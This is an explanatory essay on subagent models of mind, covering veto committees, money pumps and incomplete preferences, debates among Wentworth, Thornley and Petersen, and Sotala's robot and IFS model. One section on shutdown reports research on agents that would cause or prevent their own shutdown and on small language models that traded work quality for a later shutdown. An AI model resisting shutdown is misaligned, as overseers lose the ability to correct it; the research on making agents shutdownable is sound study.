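# Subagent Models of Mind: Coherence and Values in a Mind Made of Parts

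## The committee idea and Wentworth's mathematical argument

A subagent model of mind describes a mind as a system of interacting parts, called subagents, that each have and act on their own goals. Two proposals of this kind appeared in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued mathematically that a committee whose members each have one goal can avoid exploitation even though the committee as a whole has no single goal. Kaj Sotala began a sequence of posts, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, which builds a psychological model from neuroscience, psychotherapy and machine learning. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), Sotala describes the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no simple chain of command. Both writers oppose the view, common in economics and in writing on AI, that a mind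 is one agent that maximizes one utility function.

The idea is older than the forum. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described the mind as many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, used only two parts: an unconscious that wants sex, status and survival, and a conscious mind that works like its public relations agency and sincerely believes in nobler aims. Alexander once crossed a street to avoid a beggar, which makes little sense for someone who wants to give money or for someone who doesn't. It does make sense if one part wants to keep the money and needs the other to keep believing in its own compassion. Alexander chose these parts to fit familiar behaviour, whereas Wentworth started from the theory of rational choice and asked what sort of system it allows.

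### Preferences, utility and money pumps

In this theory an agent prefers A to B if it would give up B to get A. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If two outcomes have equal numbers, the agent is indifferent and will swap either one for the other as long as the swap is free. Such a function can exist only if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.

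Preferences can be incomplete even though an agent that faces two options has to end up with something. The agent can lack a preference between the options without being indifferent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither may still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. An indifferent person would now take the egg, because any improvement breaks a tie. A lack of preference that persists despite the extra dollar is a preferential gap, and preferences with gaps are incomplete.

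The usual argument for utility functions uses the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with a result it ranks below one it could have kept or reached. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with A, it pays for C, then for B, then for A again, and ends up with A and three cents less. Many writers on AI concluded from cases like this that an agent either maximizes a utility function or can be exploited, and that highly capable agents will therefore be maximizers.

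Thornley objected in 2023 that the theorems behind this conclusion don't support it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility (utility averaged over the possible results, weighted by probability) if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of the four, so the theorem assumes it. Exploitation doesn't appear in the theorem, and neither do dominated strategies, which are courses of action that end in a result the agent ranks below one it could have had. The pump above works on an agent whose preferences run in a circle, but not on one whose preferences merely have gaps. People disagree about whether a subtler pump would work on an agent with gaps.

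### The pizza committee

Wentworth had used the same opening four years earlier. His example is an agent choosing among four pizzas. Plain cheese is the worst and a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom is the best. If the agent has a pepperoni pizza or a mushroom pizza, it won't trade one for the other. No series of trades it would accept leads back to the pizza it started with, yet no utility function fits its preferences. If either single-topping pizza had a higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it, and if their utilities were equal, it would swap them back and forth.

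One can try to keep the single-agent picture by using what Wentworth calls a "weak" utility function. Wherever the agent has a preference, it prefers the option with the higher number, and elsewhere the numbers mean nothing. Such a function always exists for finitely many options without preference cycles, because one can order the options so that each comes after every option it is preferred to, then number them in that order. That gives cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, but swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom works equally well. Wentworth finds this inadequate because it treats the missing preference as unknown, as if the agent secretly favoured one topping and an observer had yet to learn which. There may be no such preference to learn, because the agent's settled attitude is to keep what it has, which neither numbering represents.

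A committee with two members and a veto rule can contain it. The committee accepts a change only if neither member loses by it, and otherwise keeps what it has. One member cares only about the amount of pepperoni, the other only about the amount of mushroom.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
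| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

A committee holding cheese accepts pepperoni or mushroom, since one member gains and the other stays at 0, and it accepts both toppings because both members gain. A committee holding either single topping also accepts both toppings, since one member gains and the other stays at 1. Each of these five trades fails in reverse because at least one member would drop from 1 to 0. The pepperoni member vetoes trading pepperoni for mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the opposite trade. The committee therefore makes the same choice as the agent on all twelve possible trades. The gap between pepperoni and mushroom is a real gap in preference rather than indifference, because the pepperoni member would still veto trading pepperoni for mushroom plus a dollar.

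No one can pump this committee by leading it in circles, because no accepted trade lowers any member's utility, and so no series of accepted trades can. But if a committee holding cheese has to choose between pepperoni and mushroom, the members' utilities don't determine which it picks. Wentworth granted this to a reader and said the choice would depend on the system's internal structure. A committee that never loses what it has may also miss gains it could have had, a problem that led Wentworth to withdraw part of the argument in 2023.

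### How large a committee

Wentworth's general result is that a committee with a veto rule can represent any finite set of preferences without cycles. The mathematics behind it goes back to *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941), in which Dushnik and Miller studied orderings that leave some pairs unranked. They defined the dimension of such an ordering, now usually called its order dimension, as the smallest number of complete rankings that reproduce it, meaning that one option stands above another in the ordering exactly when it does in every ranking.

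Their proof that such rankings always exist starts with any unranked pair, a and b. Edward Szpilrajn had already shown that the ordering can be extended to a complete ranking with a above b, and to another with b above a. The proof collects both rankings for every unranked pair. All of them respect the agent's existing preferences, and at least two disagree wherever the agent has no preference, so together they agree on exactly the original ordering. Finitely many options have finitely many pairs, so the collection is finite. Each ranking then goes to one committee member, who uses an option's position as its utility. For the pizzas, two rankings are enough: cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both; and cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. A single ranking would have to put mushroom and pepperoni in order, which the agent doesn't do, so the order dimension is 2.

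A more complicated agent may need more members, but never more than the size of the largest set of options that are all unranked against each other. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Dimension of a partially ordered set* attributes this limit to T. Hiraguchi. Dushnik and Miller had already shown that the number can be as large as one likes. In pizza terms, their construction uses ten toppings and twenty pizzas, ten with a single topping each and ten with all toppings but one. The agent prefers one pizza to another if it has all the other's toppings and more, and otherwise has no preference. It has no preference between olives alone and everything except olives, so some member must rank olives alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank ham alone above everything except ham. Suppose one member did both. Everything except olives includes ham, so this member would also rank it above ham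 alone, and would rank everything except ham above olives alone for the same reason. The member would then be ranking olives alone above itself, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any two toppings, so ten toppings need ten members. Wentworth notes that with infinitely many options, an infinite committee may be necessary.

### Path dependence and the market

Wentworth thinks gaps turn up wherever a system's history leaves a trace inside it, not only in cases like the pizzas. For example, a traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are path-dependent, meaning that they depend on how the system reached its present state. They contradict each other if the states are described by city alone, so Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. The two look the same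 from outside but differ in a hidden state, an internal variable that changes as the system makes its choices. No move leads directly from one version of New York to the other, so the traveller has no preference between them. The split therefore replaces the contradiction with a gap, and the committee construction applies as before.

Adding states doesn't remove every contradiction, because Wentworth splits a state only where later preferences depend on the route taken to it. A traveller who would pay to circle the same three cities for ever behaves identically on every lap, so there is nothing to split and the cycle remains. But a traveller who pays for one lap, notices and stops counts as consistent, despite having lost a little money. Wentworth accepted this in discussion, since the memory of the lap is itself a hidden state.

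Wentworth's main real-world example is the financial market. Markets are the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit, but he argues that a market generally has no utility function. Economists would say that it has no representative agent, a single investor whose choices match those of the market as a whole. The hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Suppose one trader likes shares and another likes bonds, and trading makes the first richer at the second's expense before prices return to where they began. The market as a whole now demands more shares at the same prices, because the trader who likes them has more of the money. The market also has no preference between distributions of wealth, since whoever would lose by a redistribution refuses it.

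The veto works a little differently here, because each trader cares only about their own holdings. Suppose an outsider offers $5,000 for five Apple shares without specifying which traders give up shares or how they split the money. The market accepts if some way of dividing the sale and the cash leaves no trader worse off. The whole argument is informal, and one reader who searched the economics literature with a colleague found no proof of the general claim, only a paper ruling out utility functions of a certain restricted form.

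### From choices to parts

Wentworth then applied the argument to people, who are often thought to roughly maximize a utility function because cyclic preferences would leave them open to money pumps. Evolution and competition select against waste, but there is no particular reason for them to select against path dependence, which seems common in human behaviour. Without the assumption of path independence, the same reasoning suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee. Wentworth took this as a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain many subagents in constant negotiation, and was willing to bet that a complete brain scan would one day confirm it.

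The argument is weakest where it infers parts from choices. The theorem is about which trades a system accepts, and systems with very different internal structures can accept the same trades. The pizza agent behaves like the committee in the table, whose members each care about one topping, but it behaves equally like a committee whose members both enjoy both toppings and disagree only about which is better, as in Dushnik and Miller's two rankings. No sequence of offers could distinguish these committees from each other, or from a single agent with a habit of keeping its pizza. Gaps in preferences can also arise without parts. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) names disagreement among several decision makers as one source of incompleteness, but also lists lack of information about someone's preferences and limits on a person's ability to tell options apart.

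One reader of Wentworth's post objected that such representation theorems prove too much, since people who call the mind a set of subagents mean something more substantial than that it has incomplete preferences without cycles. Wentworth replied that the absence of cycles is already a severe restriction, which most conceivable systems violate. He also conjectured that committee-like behaviour should rarely evolve without a committee-like structure, because a mind built from subagents can vary its parts without ever falling into wasteful cycles, whereas almost any small change to a differently built mind would introduce some. The conjecture is plausible, but the theorem does not support it.

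Other readers defended the post more modestly, saying it was meant as a description. Economists model a shopper as maximizing utility without supposing that the shopper actually calculates it, and one can model a person as a committee in the same way. This defence seems right about the mathematics, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting, because a description that fits minds both with and without parts is no evidence that a mind has parts.

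Wentworth agreed with a reader that his argument depends mostly on the veto rule. Under majority voting, members with orderly preferences can produce a money pump. If three members rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Sotala starts from this kind of failure, since many ways of combining several agents' preferences yield no consistent ordering. The veto rule is also hard to reconcile with the fact that people often do things that some part of them objects to. One commenter suggested counting only the subagents strong enough to block the decision in question. That makes the model more believable, but someone would then have to say which subagents are strong enough before seeing the decision.

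### Committees under uncertainty

Everything so far concerns choices whose results are certain. Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty an unexploitable, path-dependent system would behave like a committee of Bayesian members, and called this "a wide-open problem". A Bayesian member assigns its own probabilities to states of the world and its own utilities to consequences, and judges a gamble by its expected utility.

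Decision theorists had in fact solved a good part of this already. Nau surveys the results. Robert Aumann, and later Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, dropped completeness while keeping a single set of probabilities, and represented preferences by a set of utility functions. Others kept a single utility function and let the probabilities vary. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane let both vary and obtained a set of probability-utility pairs, which is to say a set of Bayesian members. Write X(s,c) for the chance that gamble X yields consequence c in state s. The agent then finds X at least as good as Y exactly when, for every pair (p, u) in the set,

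Σₛ p(s) Σ꜀ u(c) X(s,c) ≥ Σₛ p(s) Σ꜀ u(c) Y(s,c).

This is the veto rule again, with expected utility in place of utility.

Nau shows that deleting completeness from the standard axioms gives a committee, but some members may value the same prize differently in different states of the world, so their beliefs can't be separated from their values. The axiom that normally separates the two extends a preference between prizes from one event to every other event, and an agent with many preference gaps has few such preferences to extend. In Nau's example with three states and three prizes, the ordinary axioms allow a certain gamble to be worth as little as 0.5, although every proper probability-utility pair that fits the agent's preferences gives it a value of at least 0.564. A stronger version of the axiom removes this discrepancy, and a set of probability-utility pairs is then enough to represent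 the preferences.

So a committee of Bayesians has solid mathematical support for a single moment of choice. Nau's theorems don't cover the part of Wentworth's conjecture about history and exploitation. Nau assumes the axioms rather than deriving them from the absence of a money pump, and the agent in the theorems has no past for its preferences to depend on.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, approaches committees differently, by asking when subagents would benefit from forming a larger agent. On the mentoring page *Richard Ngo*, he writes that existing frameworks describe poorly how agents model, threaten or merge with each other. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent favours the outcomes it makes likely, and its utility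 for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because training a language model amounts to maximizing it. Subagents combine by logarithmic pooling: for each outcome, each member's probability is raised to the power of that member's weight, the results are multiplied, and the products are rescaled so that they total 1 across outcomes. A member benefits if outcomes drawn from the pool have higher average utility for it than outcomes drawn from its own distribution.

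Logarithmic pooling can benefit every agent. Suppose two agents each give 80% to a pizza with both toppings. One gives 19% to pepperoni alone and 1% to mushroom alone, and the other does the reverse. Pooled with equal weights, they give about 90% to both toppings and 5% to each single topping. Each agent's average score rises from −0.54 to −0.51 because the pool gives more probability to the pizza they both favor. If they averaged their probabilities instead, each would face a 10% chance of getting only the topping it dislikes, and its score would fall to −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that whenever averaging makes some members gain, it makes another lose. With only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails as well, because the pool lies between the two agents' probabilities and at least one of them must lose. With three or more outcomes it can work, but for some groups of agents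 no choice of weights works.

Two of their other theorems apply more directly to minds. The first shows that a member may gain from joining a group while a subagent inside that member loses, so harmony at one level of a mind doesn't guarantee harmony at the level below. The second shows that one can split any distribution into any number of distinct subagents, which is the same ambiguity that the pizza agent has. The result doesn't settle Wentworth's conjecture, because it uses a single distribution for both an agent's beliefs and its goals. Unlike a veto committee, the larger agent can compare any two outcomes, since its members have given up their vetoes and its utility is, up to a constant, the weighted sum of theirs.

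## Do the members have reason to merge into one agent?

A veto committee can miss gains that all its members would have liked, and in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) conclude that this gives the members a reason to give up their vetoes. They credit the objection to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that a market of utility maximizers will itself become a utility maximizer. Traders can sign contracts with each other, but Wentworth's 2019 model allowed only direct trades of goods. A single agent with gaps in its preferences could do something similar to signing a contract by binding itself in advance or by changing its own preferences. If Soares is right, a committee of subagents will eventually become an agent with one utility function.

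### A contract between two pizza eaters

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David have to share one pizza. They get a few random offers to swap the one they start with for another, and either of them can veto a swap.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom and would accept a swap from mushroom to pepperoni. John likes anchovy least, so he vetoes any swap to it. David likes anchovy most, so he vetoes any swap away from it. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and could swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza even though they both prefer pepperoni.

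Before any offers arrive, John and David could agree that John will allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David will allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these concessions turn some mushroom into pepperoni. But if David's concession is used much more often than John's, David loses a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize the contract by having each man waive his veto with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

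Suppose, for example, that the pair start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and get at most one offer. With probability 0.2 they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and with probability 0.5 they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If John always waives his veto and David waives his with probability 0.4, then a probability of 0.2 moves from mushroom to anchovy, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 moves from anchovy to pepperoni.

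| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| John always waives, David with probability 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Both always waive | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

David would refuse a contract under which both always waive, because his expected utility would fall from 2 to 1.9. The randomized contract benefits both men whatever the exact sizes of their utilities, because its only overall effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni. Either man can still lose on a particular day, as John does whenever they swap mushroom for anchovy.

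### From the contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers option B to option A but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. They argue that a randomized contract can always improve on such preferences. The agent adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C a more common result, and raising the second makes it less common. If setting both to 1 makes C rarer than before, the agent can lower the probability of preferring B to C until C is as common as it was. If it makes C more common, the agent lowers the other probability instead. Either way, some probability moves from A to B. Strongly incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, because the agent does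 better by its own standards by adding the missing preferences in this way.

Once no such trio is left, the preferences fit a utility function. Options with no preference between them go into the same group. Every option in one group ranks the same way against every option in another, so the groups can be put in order and numbered. The 2019 pepperoni and mushroom committee already passes this test if its four pizzas are the only options. Wentworth and Lorell would give its two single-topping pizzas equal utility and explain its refusal to swap them by supposing that an agent trades only for some small gain. But adding mushroom plus a dollar as an option makes the preferences strongly incomplete, since the committee prefers that to plain mushroom and ranks neither against pepperoni. Small improvements like this are almost always possible, so the argument applies to most real gaps in preferences.

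It also poses a challenge for economists. If a market has no representative agent, someone could in principle design the missing contracts and charge a fee for arranging them.

Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as a sketch and hope someone else will prove it properly. One difficulty is that John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizza for mushroom, it would make sense to accept a mushroom pizza just to swap it for sausage. Accounting for later trades means replacing each man's utilities with values that include future opportunities, and those values change with time and information. Wentworth and Lorell note that planning ahead and then trading short-sightedly does make sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. The argument also assumes that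 both men expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, although they could then bet with or insure each other.

### Two money pumps and the Caprice Rule

Thornley replied that the problem is the veto rule, not the gaps in preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences is vulnerable to two money pumps, which the same three pizzas can illustrate. In the souring pump, the agent starts with pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for mushroom. An agent that chooses arbitrarily whenever it lacks a preference may make both swaps and end up with mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni. In the sweetening pump, the agent starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The veto rule protects a committee from the souring pump, because the committee never gives up pepperoni for anchovy. But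 the rule fails in the sweetening pump, because the committee turns down anchovy and so never gets pepperoni.

Thornley's alternative is the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule by Brian Weatherson. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rejects a sequence if another available one ends in something at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the sweetening pump, the rule excludes keeping the mushroom pizza, so the agent accepts anchovy and may then stop or go on to pepperoni. In the souring pump, an agent that has given up pepperoni for anchovy keeps the anchovy. The agent never has to act against a preference, because its past choices decide between options only when it has no preference. An agent with cyclic preferences could also escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, but at some point it would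 have to take an option it likes less.

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule still has no utility function. It might swap anchovy for mushroom, swap back, and then refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni. A utility maximizer that made the first two swaps would have to value anchovy and mushroom equally, and so would accept pepperoni.

Thornley then posed a dilemma for anyone who expects agents to fill in the gaps in their preferences. An agent that foresees the trades can follow the Caprice Rule and lose nothing. An agent that doesn't foresee them may miss out on pepperoni without knowing it, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

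The dilemma doesn't apply to a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent, and Thornley accepted that such a designer could sometimes gain by filling in gaps. But that doesn't support the traditional claim that advanced agents will become maximizers on their own. The designer could leave the gaps alone, and filling them in doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent will choose once between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved version of A, and half the time choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of getting an option when it could have had the improved version is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which equals 0.5 whatever p is. Giving the agent a fixed preference for A or B therefore makes no difference.

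### Unknown offers

Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will get to make. When John and David are offered anchovy, they don't know whether they will later be offered pepperoni. He suspected that Thornley's small examples worked only because they left out most of the trades possible in a realistic environment.

Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is an even chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow, and the agent would accept it with probability r. If the agent takes anchovy now, it will end up with pepperoni with probability 0.5r and with anchovy otherwise. The agent compares this gamble with keeping mushroom. If it prefers the gamble, it takes the anchovy. If it has no preference, neither choice is a dominated strategy.

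Another reader thought this was too lenient on the agent. Turning the gamble down looks like a mistake, because every possible result is either better than mushroom or unranked against it. Thornley responded with an example about love and money. A career as an accountant scores 0 for love and 10 for money, or 11 for money with a small raise. A career as a musician scores 10 for love and 0 for money. The person choosing has no exact rate for trading love against money. One weighting gives love 0.6 and money 0.4, and the other reverses them. The person prefers a career only if it scores higher on both weightings.

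A gamble with a 10% chance of accountancy with the raise and a 90% chance of music has expected scores of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. If love has the greater weight, the gamble scores 5.84 and ordinary accountancy scores 4. If money has the greater weight, the gamble scores 4.26 and ordinary accountancy scores 6. The person therefore has no preference between the two, even though the gamble can lead only to better-paid accountancy or to music, which the person can't rank against ordinary accountancy. This seems reasonable, since taking the gamble will probably mean giving up nearly all the money accountancy pays.

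The reader's principle also has the more general problem of producing preference cycles, as Francis and Gustafsson (2025) show in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Their example uses pizzas instead of letters and has three gambles and three equally likely states of the world.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Y | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
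| Z | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

X gives a better pizza than Y in state 1, and in the other two states the agent doesn't rank X's pizza against Y's, so by the reader's principle the agent must prefer X to Y. For the same reason, it must prefer Y to Z and Z to X.

Francis and Gustafsson do think that an agent with gaps should sometimes prefer one gamble to another even though it doesn't give a preferred result in any state. Suppose someone can't rank being a lawyer against being a poet, even if either job pays a dollar more. One gamble makes this person a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. Another makes them a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar either way. However the coin lands, the person has no preference between the two results. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the person should still prefer the second gamble, because it gives the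 same chance of each career and an extra dollar.

Their main argument starts from options that anyone can rank, such as an apple and poison. It shouldn't matter whether you get the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the reverse, and the same goes for an orange and poison. They also assume that preferences are transitive and that, when comparing two gambles, you can ignore states in which both give the same result. It follows that even someone who can't rank the apple and the orange shouldn't care which fruit comes with heads and which with tails. If the same holds for lawyer and poet, you can switch the careers between heads and tails without making the gamble worse, and the extra dollar then makes it better.

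John and David's contract has the same structure. It never replaces a pizza with one they both prefer, since it only swaps mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. Overall, though, it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni. On Francis and Gustafsson's view, an agent with the pair's preferences should therefore prefer the contract to the veto rule, if it can choose before it knows which offer will come. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's claim that the contract is an improvement, but it doesn't by itself fill in the gap. The pair could allow every swap from mushroom to anchovy and allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with any probability, and as a committee they have no preference among these plans. Once they settle on a probability of 0.4, however, they behave like one person who values anchovy and pepperoni equally and mushroom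 less.

### Does choosing a plan complete the preferences?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formally defends agents with gaps in their preferences. He proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent identifies the open plans that it doesn't rank below any other open plan, then picks any of these that was not worse than a plan available earlier. Petersen assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. He proves that an agent that knows which choices lie ahead and follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result extends to uncertainty if the agent works backwards from the last possible choices to the first. It also holds for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

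Petersen then asks whether a long series of choices would gradually fill in the gaps in an agent's preferences. He argues that it wouldn't if the agent knows what choices may come or can assign probabilities to them. His example is a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

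Petersen proves limits on how far choices the agent had never thought of can close the gaps in its preferences. If they lead only to outcomes that were already available, no gaps close. If they bring new outcomes, some gaps may close but others must remain. Suppose the outcomes can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they are in the same class. Then the number of outcomes among which its choice stays arbitrary is always at least the number of classes. For example, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy another, so the choice between pepperoni and anchovy stays open. The theorem doesn't cover John and David's full menu, because mushroom and anchovy are both comparable with cheese but not with each other. It doesn't cover chance events either.

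Wentworth answered that Petersen's agent still completes its preferences, only at the start. It picks one of the acceptable plans and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete, even if it isn't known in advance which plan it will pick. Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that can have mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy may take anchovy today and pepperoni tomorrow, while both remain acceptable to it.

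Each of them is partly right. An observer who sees the agent carry out one plan may be unable to distinguish it from a utility maximizer, but can tell the difference if they can offer it the same choice repeatedly or slightly improve one of the options.

A concession by Petersen matters more for subagents. His theorems concern a single agent whose preferences happen to have gaps, and he accepted that collusion would be a major obstacle to creating gaps by combining subagents. Members with their own utilities gain from bargaining away their vetoes, but a single agent with a gap may contain no one who would gain from closing it. Thornley concedes, though, that such an agent may have no reason to keep the gap either. If it came to prefer anchovy to pepperoni, it would always choose anchovy, and its present preferences already allow that. So an agent doesn't need a utility function to avoid dominated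 strategies, but members who can make binding contracts and expect the same offers do have a reason to merge.

### Agents that accept shutdown

The dispute matters for AI safety because an agent with complete preferences would nearly always prefer an earlier or a later shutdown, and so have a reason to cause or prevent shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have a preferential gap between any two courses of action that end in shutdown at different times. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such agents would tend to close those gaps.

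Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these gaps maximizes expected utility while ignoring its chances of running for a longer or shorter time. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested a training method on simple agents in grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then extended it to language models, lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing the same running time. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes tests in which two small models could accept lower-quality work in exchange for a better chance of a later shutdown. Training reduced the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects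 that the method reduces performance too much, because an agent that picks its running time at random will often choose a short run even when a longer one would let it achieve far more.

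## Sotala's model: how a mind of subagents acts, gets stuck and holds values

John and David could improve on their vetoes because each knew what the other wanted and could hold him to a contract. In Sotala's model, the subagents see only the results of each other's actions, which makes such a contract hard to arrange.

In *Sequence introduction* (2019), Sotala calls the usual way of explaining behaviour, by the beliefs and goals of a single agent, a leaky abstraction. Programmers use this term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to matter. The single-agent explanation fails, for example, when someone wants to write a letter, has time to write it and looks at their phone instead. Sotala thinks earlier writers on LessWrong blamed cognitive biases for such behaviour because they assumed a single agent. He also thinks learning about biases hasn't made people much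 more effective. He proposes describing the parts of the mind instead.

### A robot that avoids catastrophes

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), Sotala designs an imaginary robot that learns by trying actions and repeating those that bring rewards. Outside a simulation, one bad action can wreck the robot, and if it narrowly escapes, it may forget and do the same thing again. Lipton and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a learning system should keep a permanent memory of danger states, situations that came shortly before a catastrophe. The system uses these to train a fear model, which predicts how likely a new situation is to end badly. If burning a finger on the stove is the catastrophe, reaching for the stove is a danger state. Seeing the stove could also count as one, but then the robot might avoid kitchens altogether.

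That method needs someone to label the catastrophes in advance. Sotala's robot instead has sensors for damage and low battery. They send distress signals into a global workspace, a shared channel that holds one item at a time and that all the subsystems can read. When distress passes a threshold, the robot stops everything else and gets away. It stores a memory of the event and what led up to it, then replays that memory to train a fear model. The fear model then sends its own distress signals whenever it detects similar features, whether the robot sees them or only imagines them while planning. The fear model can easily overgeneralize. Little Albert, a baby in a famous experiment, learned to fear a rat because a researcher made a loud noise whenever Albert saw it, and he then became afraid of other furry things.

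Fear comes too late if the danger can chase the robot. Sotala's example is protesters against technological unemployment who carry flamethrowers. He therefore gives each fear model a manager, a subagent that learns which situations trigger the fear and blocks actions that lead to them. The fear model recognizes the protesters' signs, while the manager keeps the robot away from their headquarters. The idea comes from Saunders and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model to predict which actions a human overseer would forbid and to block them. If the fear model is triggered anyway, another subagent, called a firefighter, tries to end the fear as quickly as possible.

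The robot also has a default planner, which proposes whatever it expects to bring the most reward but has few votes. Finally, a self-narrator watches the intentions and actions that pass through the workspace and turns them into the story of one agent who decided to make breakfast and made it. The self-narrator has no record of which subagent proposed what, so a robot with many subagents will describe itself as having one mind.

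Sotala admits that managers aren't strictly necessary. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually teach the robot to avoid frightening situations, but a dedicated manager learns this faster. The design shows that such parts would be useful, but not that every learning system will develop them.

### From the robot to therapy

Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy developed by Richard Schwartz, has parts that closely match the robot's.

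| In the robot | In IFS | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored catastrophe and its fear model | Exile | Holds the pain of past romantic rejections |
| Manager | Manager | Stops the person from asking anyone out |
| Firefighter | Firefighter | Makes the person drink after a new rejection |
| No subagent has an outsized share of the votes | Self | The person feels calm and curious |

Sotala had long dismissed IFS as nonsense, partly because its theory describes parts splitting off to protect the rest of the mind from damage. He couldn't see why evolution would produce a mind that painful experiences could damage in this way. In his version, such experiences add to a list of situations to avoid, without damaging the mind. Even a minor childhood upset can add to the list if the child felt unable to cope. An exile is a memory that the mind stores separately so as not to forget it. He also reinterprets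 the Self, which IFS describes as a compassionate core that everyone has, as the state a mind returns to when no subagent is overriding the others.

Sotala presents the robot as a deliberate simplification and argues only that something like IFS could be true. He designed it to explain IFS, so its resemblance to IFS is weaker evidence than it would be if someone who had never heard of the therapy had arrived at the same design.

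### The voting rule

Subagents act by submitting items to the workspace, such as a feeling of fear or an intention to make breakfast. When several subagents submit the same item, their submissions count as votes for it. At each step the robot picks one item at random, with a probability equal to its share of the votes. An intention becomes an action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps.

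Suppose an intention has to stay for three steps in a row before the robot acts on it, and the votes don't change. An intention with a fifth of the votes has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 chance of filling any given three steps. With four fifths of the votes, the chance is 0.512. On average, the robot will take about 155 steps to act on the weaker intention and about 5 to act on the stronger one.

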